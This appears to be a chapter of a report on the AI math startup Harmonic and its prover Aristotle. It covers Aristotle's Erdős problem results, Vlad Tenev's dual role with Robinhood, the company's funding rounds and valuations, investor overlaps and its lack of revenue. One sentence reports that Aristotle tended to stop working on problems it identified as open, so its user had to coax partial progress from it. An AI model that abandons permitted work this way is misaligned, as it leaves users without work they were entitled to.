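The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and Bloom has had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to solve one of two versions of problem 124.

The problem starts with several different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. If you subtract 1 from each base and add up the reciprocals, the total must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list all their powers in order, including a 1 for each base:

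1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

In the easier version, Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from this list, using each entry at most once. The answer is yes, and the proof is short. Brown's criterion is the known result that a list starting with 1 can make every positive whole number if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it.

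To check this, let M be the next entry in the list. For a base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power not yet listed. Since dᵉ is at least M, this sum is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1). The reciprocals 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, so the sums for all the bases add up to at least M − 1, and M passes the test.

The harder version, which Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996, excludes the 1s and other small powers. The list then fails the criterion at the start, and Aristotle's proof doesn't help. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found the easy solution "within hours".

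Bloom confirmed in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in that form. But he considered it about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it. He had just written it on the site and moved on. He also suspected that the same problem had appeared in a contest, in which case it might have been in Aristotle's training data. Tenev responded to the result by saying that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". In its VERINA announcement, Harmonic wrote of Erdős problems "unsolved for decades", which is true but suggests that people had spent decades trying to solve them.

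Within weeks, Aristotle contributed to a stronger result, the resolution of Erdős problem #728. In January 2026, Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős problem #728*, described it as the first problem from Bloom's site that people regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. The system combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle. By July 2026, Aristotle had also found formal solutions to eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. According to *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), it tended to stop working on problems it identified as open, so the mathematician prompting it had to find ways to ask for partial progress.

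## People, money and Tenev's part-time role

Harmonic produced these results with a small staff, and one of its founders already had a full-time job elsewhere. Achim runs the company as chief executive. Tenev is executive chairman. OODA Loop's *Robinhood CEO’s AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* described this in July 2025 as "a non-operating role", although an executive chairman usually helps to manage a company. On a 2025 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Tenev called Harmonic's staff "those guys", then switched to "we" when he described their progress.

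The headline of Harmonic's June 2024 press release called the company "Backed by Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev", as if he were an outside investor, but the text below gave his title as co-founder and executive chairman. He was probably both a founder and an investor. In July 2024, *How memestock mania forced CEO Vlad Tenev to reinvent Robinhood—and himself* (Roberts, 2024) reported that Tenev had recently led a funding round in a startup working on AI's mathematical skills. Roberts didn't name the startup, but it was almost certainly Harmonic. Neither source gives the amount.

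The release also confirms 2023 as the founding year, as does the timeline on Harmonic's website.

### What Robinhood told its shareholders

Each spring Robinhood sends shareholders a proxy statement, which explains what they will vote on and includes a short biography of each director. Tenev's biography did not mention Harmonic in April 2024, two months before Harmonic's public debut, or in April 2025, when Harmonic had already raised $75 million. The 2025 statement did include Baiju Bhatt's new job as head of Aetherflux, an energy company, and another director's seat on the board of a non-profit. In April 2026 Robinhood added a sentence calling Tenev executive chairman and co-founder of Harmonic.

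Shareholders who voted on Tenev's re-election in June 2025 could not have learned about Harmonic from his biography in the proxy statement. The proxy statements have a standard heading for directorships at other public companies, but Harmonic is private. Tenev hadn't hidden Harmonic, which had put his name in a headline.

The obvious worry for those shareholders is how much time Tenev spends on Harmonic. Roberts mentioned the startup in one clause of a long Fortune cover story and did not discuss how much of Tenev's week it took. Tenev told Cheeky Pint that Robinhood's senior executives come to the office five days a week, managers four and other staff three, and that leaders must hold themselves to a higher standard than everyone else. If he follows that rule himself, he works on Harmonic only in the time left after a full week at Robinhood.

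In *Trade Winds*, an October 2025 profile from Index Ventures, Tenev said the most important lesson he had learned was to focus. "I like to do a lot of things," he said, and he described asking himself whether he was solving a problem or "just visiting it". He was speaking about his work in general and did not apply the lesson to Harmonic.

Robinhood did well while Tenev held both posts. Its shares had fallen to $6.81 in 2022, a year after going public at $38, and by October 2025 the company was worth nearly $100 billion. But interest rates had eased, small investors had returned to the market, and regulators had become friendlier, so it is unclear from the recovery whether his second job hurt the company. Shareholders who thought it did would have had little power to act. According to Roberts, Tenev and Bhatt together held more than 60% of the votes in 2024, although they owned only 14%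 of the company.

### A small staff

In September 2024 Hammer wrote that Harmonic was hiring AI researchers, mathematicians and experts in distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together on one job. The researchers design the model and its training. Mathematicians can write example proofs and translate problems into Lean, as Harmonic's staff did for MiniF2F and the Olympiad. The distributed-systems engineers keep a very large number of proof attempts running at once.

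One publicly named early employee is Aidan Swope, who defended the MiniF2F results to other Lean users in 2024. Hammer also credited the founding team with experience training large models at Helm.ai and Quora, both former employers of Achim.

In 2024 Tenev told Sequoia Capital that Harmonic was "still a small company". Welcome to the Jungle's undated job listing, *Harmonic*, gave the company's size as 1 to 20 employees and advertised four jobs. It mentions the $75 million round but no later one, so it probably dates from before July 2025. The Generalist called Harmonic a 20-person startup in the title of its interview about the Olympiad. In January 2026 Axios reported that the company had fewer than 30 employees and wanted between 50 and 75.

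By then Harmonic had raised almost $10 million per employee, more than salaries alone can explain. The company told Axios it would spend much of its latest funding on computing.

### The first investors and three funding rounds

Harmonic's first outside money came from individuals. In August 2024 Victor reported in The Information that documents shown to prospective investors listed early investments from Adam D'Angelo, Yuri Milner and Micky Malka. D'Angelo founded Quora, Milner founded the investment firm DST Global, and Malka founded Ribbit Capital, which specializes in financial companies.

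Three much larger funding rounds followed. Startups usually call such rounds Series A, Series B and so on. In each one, investors buy newly issued shares at an agreed price, which implies a value for the whole company. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the cash raised in the round.

| | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2024 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
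| Amount | $75 million | $100 million | $120 million |
| Lead investor | Sequoia Capital | Kleiner Perkins | Ribbit Capital |
| Post-money valuation | $325 million | $875 million | $1.45 billion |
| Share of company sold | 23% | 11% | 8% |

The last row is the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation. The three rounds add up to $295 million. In October 2025, before the Series C, Index Ventures gave Harmonic's total funding as $175 million, the sum of the first two rounds. Either that figure excluded the early investments or Harmonic had counted them as part of the Series A.

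Victor had reported that Harmonic was in talks to raise $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $250 million. When the Series A closed, Verdict put the post-money valuation at $325 million, which is $250 million plus the $75 million raised. Harmonic had therefore sold 50% more shares than in the reported talks, at the same price per share.

Harmonic named Index Ventures as the other large investor in that round. Smaller investors included GreatPoint Ventures, Blossom Capital, partners of DST Global, the technology executive Nikesh Arora and the actor Jared Leto. Andrew Reed, a partner at Sequoia, joined Achim and Tenev on the board. The money was meant to speed up the development of mathematical superintelligence.

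The Series B had a more commercial purpose. Harmonic said it would use the money to develop the technology and build it into "useful and delightful real-world applications". Its press release also mentioned progress towards commercializing Aristotle. Paradigm, a firm known for investing in cryptocurrency, joined the round, and Charlie Cheever, who founded Quora with D'Angelo, invested again. According to TMCnet's *Harmonic Raises $100M Series B to Scale Mathematical Superintelligence*, the Kleiner Perkins partner Ilya Fushman, a physicist, joined the board.

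Harmonic announced the Series B before its Olympiad result, when the strongest public evidence for Aristotle was a year-old score on MiniF2F. Even so, the pre-money valuation was $775 million, 2.4 times the company's valuation ten months earlier. The investors may have seen newer work in private.

Harmonic's valuation rose again after the Olympiad result and the release of the app and the API. The Series C valued the company at $1.33 billion before the new money, about 50% more than in July. Harmonic noted that it was now a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* said the money would help develop its reasoning model. The new investor was Emerson Collective, the firm of Laurene Powell Jobs. In January 2026 Axios reported that the chipmaker Nvidia was joining the same round, and gave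 the same total and valuation.

The rising price let Harmonic raise more money each time while giving up less of the company. If it issued no other shares, the people who owned all of it before the Series A would still have owned this fraction after the Series C:

(1 − 75/325) × (1 − 100/875) × (1 − 120/1450) ≈ 0.62

Those owners include the two founders, the early investors and any employees with shares. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because startups usually keep issuing shares to new staff. The $1.45 billion valuation is also based on the price that a few investors paid for a small part of the company, and nobody had offered that much for all of Harmonic.

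### Investors who had already backed Robinhood

At least three of Harmonic's main investors had earlier invested in Robinhood. Index Ventures put in $500,000 in October 2013, making it the largest investor in Robinhood's seed round. Hammer met Tenev and Bhatt that year, agreed a $13 million investment with them in 2014, and later wrote the article announcing Index's investment in Harmonic. Sequoia Capital's *Vlad Tenev* dates the firm's partnership with him to 2018 and names Reed, the partner who later joined Harmonic's board.

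Malka's connection is the closest. In January 2021, small investors were buying GameStop and other fashionable shares in such volume that Robinhood suddenly had to post $3 billion in collateral. Roberts writes that Tenev got his mentor Malka out of bed by 4:30 a.m. to help raise the money. They raised more than $1 billion that day and over $3.4 billion by the weekend, from investors including Ribbit and Sequoia. Robinhood also blocked purchases of GameStop and a dozen other shares, which reduced the collateral it had to post.

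These investors had watched Tenev go through a crisis and a collapse in Robinhood's share price, and their trust in him probably made it easier for a company without a product to raise $75 million. Achim also brought in investors, D'Angelo and Cheever from Quora. Friendship can't fully explain the later rounds, since Emerson Collective and Nvidia were new investors and paid the higher price. Robinhood itself does not gain a stake in Harmonic by having investors in common with it.

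The overlap makes the Series C valuation weaker evidence of what Harmonic was worth. When a new investor leads a round, someone with no existing stake has agreed to the price. Ribbit already owned Harmonic shares from the Series B, and Malka had been an investor from early on. An existing owner has some interest in a high valuation because it raises the value of its shares. But Ribbit was also investing new money, which gave it a reason not to overpay.

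Malka also joined Robinhood's board in 2022, so he helps supervise Tenev as Robinhood's chief executive while his own firm, Ribbit, is a major investor in Harmonic. These roles could conflict, because an investor in Harmonic might want Tenev to spend more time there, while a director of Robinhood should want him to spend less. Robinhood classed Malka as an independent director in its April 2026 proxy statement. Its explanation covers Ribbit's holding of Robinhood shares, which had fallen to 5% or less by the end of 2024, and Ribbit's transactions with Robinhood, but does not mention Ribbit's investment in Harmonic. This is not evidence that Malka favoured either company, but the possible conflict is more specific than the general question of Tenev's time.

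### Revenue

Harmonic is a for-profit company, but it had no revenue when it raised the Series C. Crowdfund Insider's *Robinhood CEO-Backed Harmonic Becomes Unicorn on Series C* noted that the company had not disclosed its revenue or number of users, and that it still had to show that people would keep paying for mathematical rigour. Two months later the API was still free, and Harmonic told Axios it wasn't ready to announce how or when it would charge.

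In 2025, Collison asked Tenev about Harmonic's revenue model. Tenev replied that the company wanted to get "really, really good at solving math problems" and explained why checking proofs mattered, but did not name a source of income. He then described a phone app that could photograph the Riemann hypothesis on a chalkboard and return a verified proof.

The founders saw a market in software verification. In 2024 Achim told Sequoia Capital that programmers dreamed of being able to check that their code was correct, and Tenev expected most software to be formally verified within five to ten years. Verification had been too expensive for ordinary programs because it needed specialists, and Tenev thought AI would remove that cost. In October 2026, nearly a year after investors had valued it at $1.45 billion, Harmonic began to offer verification for programs in C, a widely used programming language,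 and for chip designs in Verilog.
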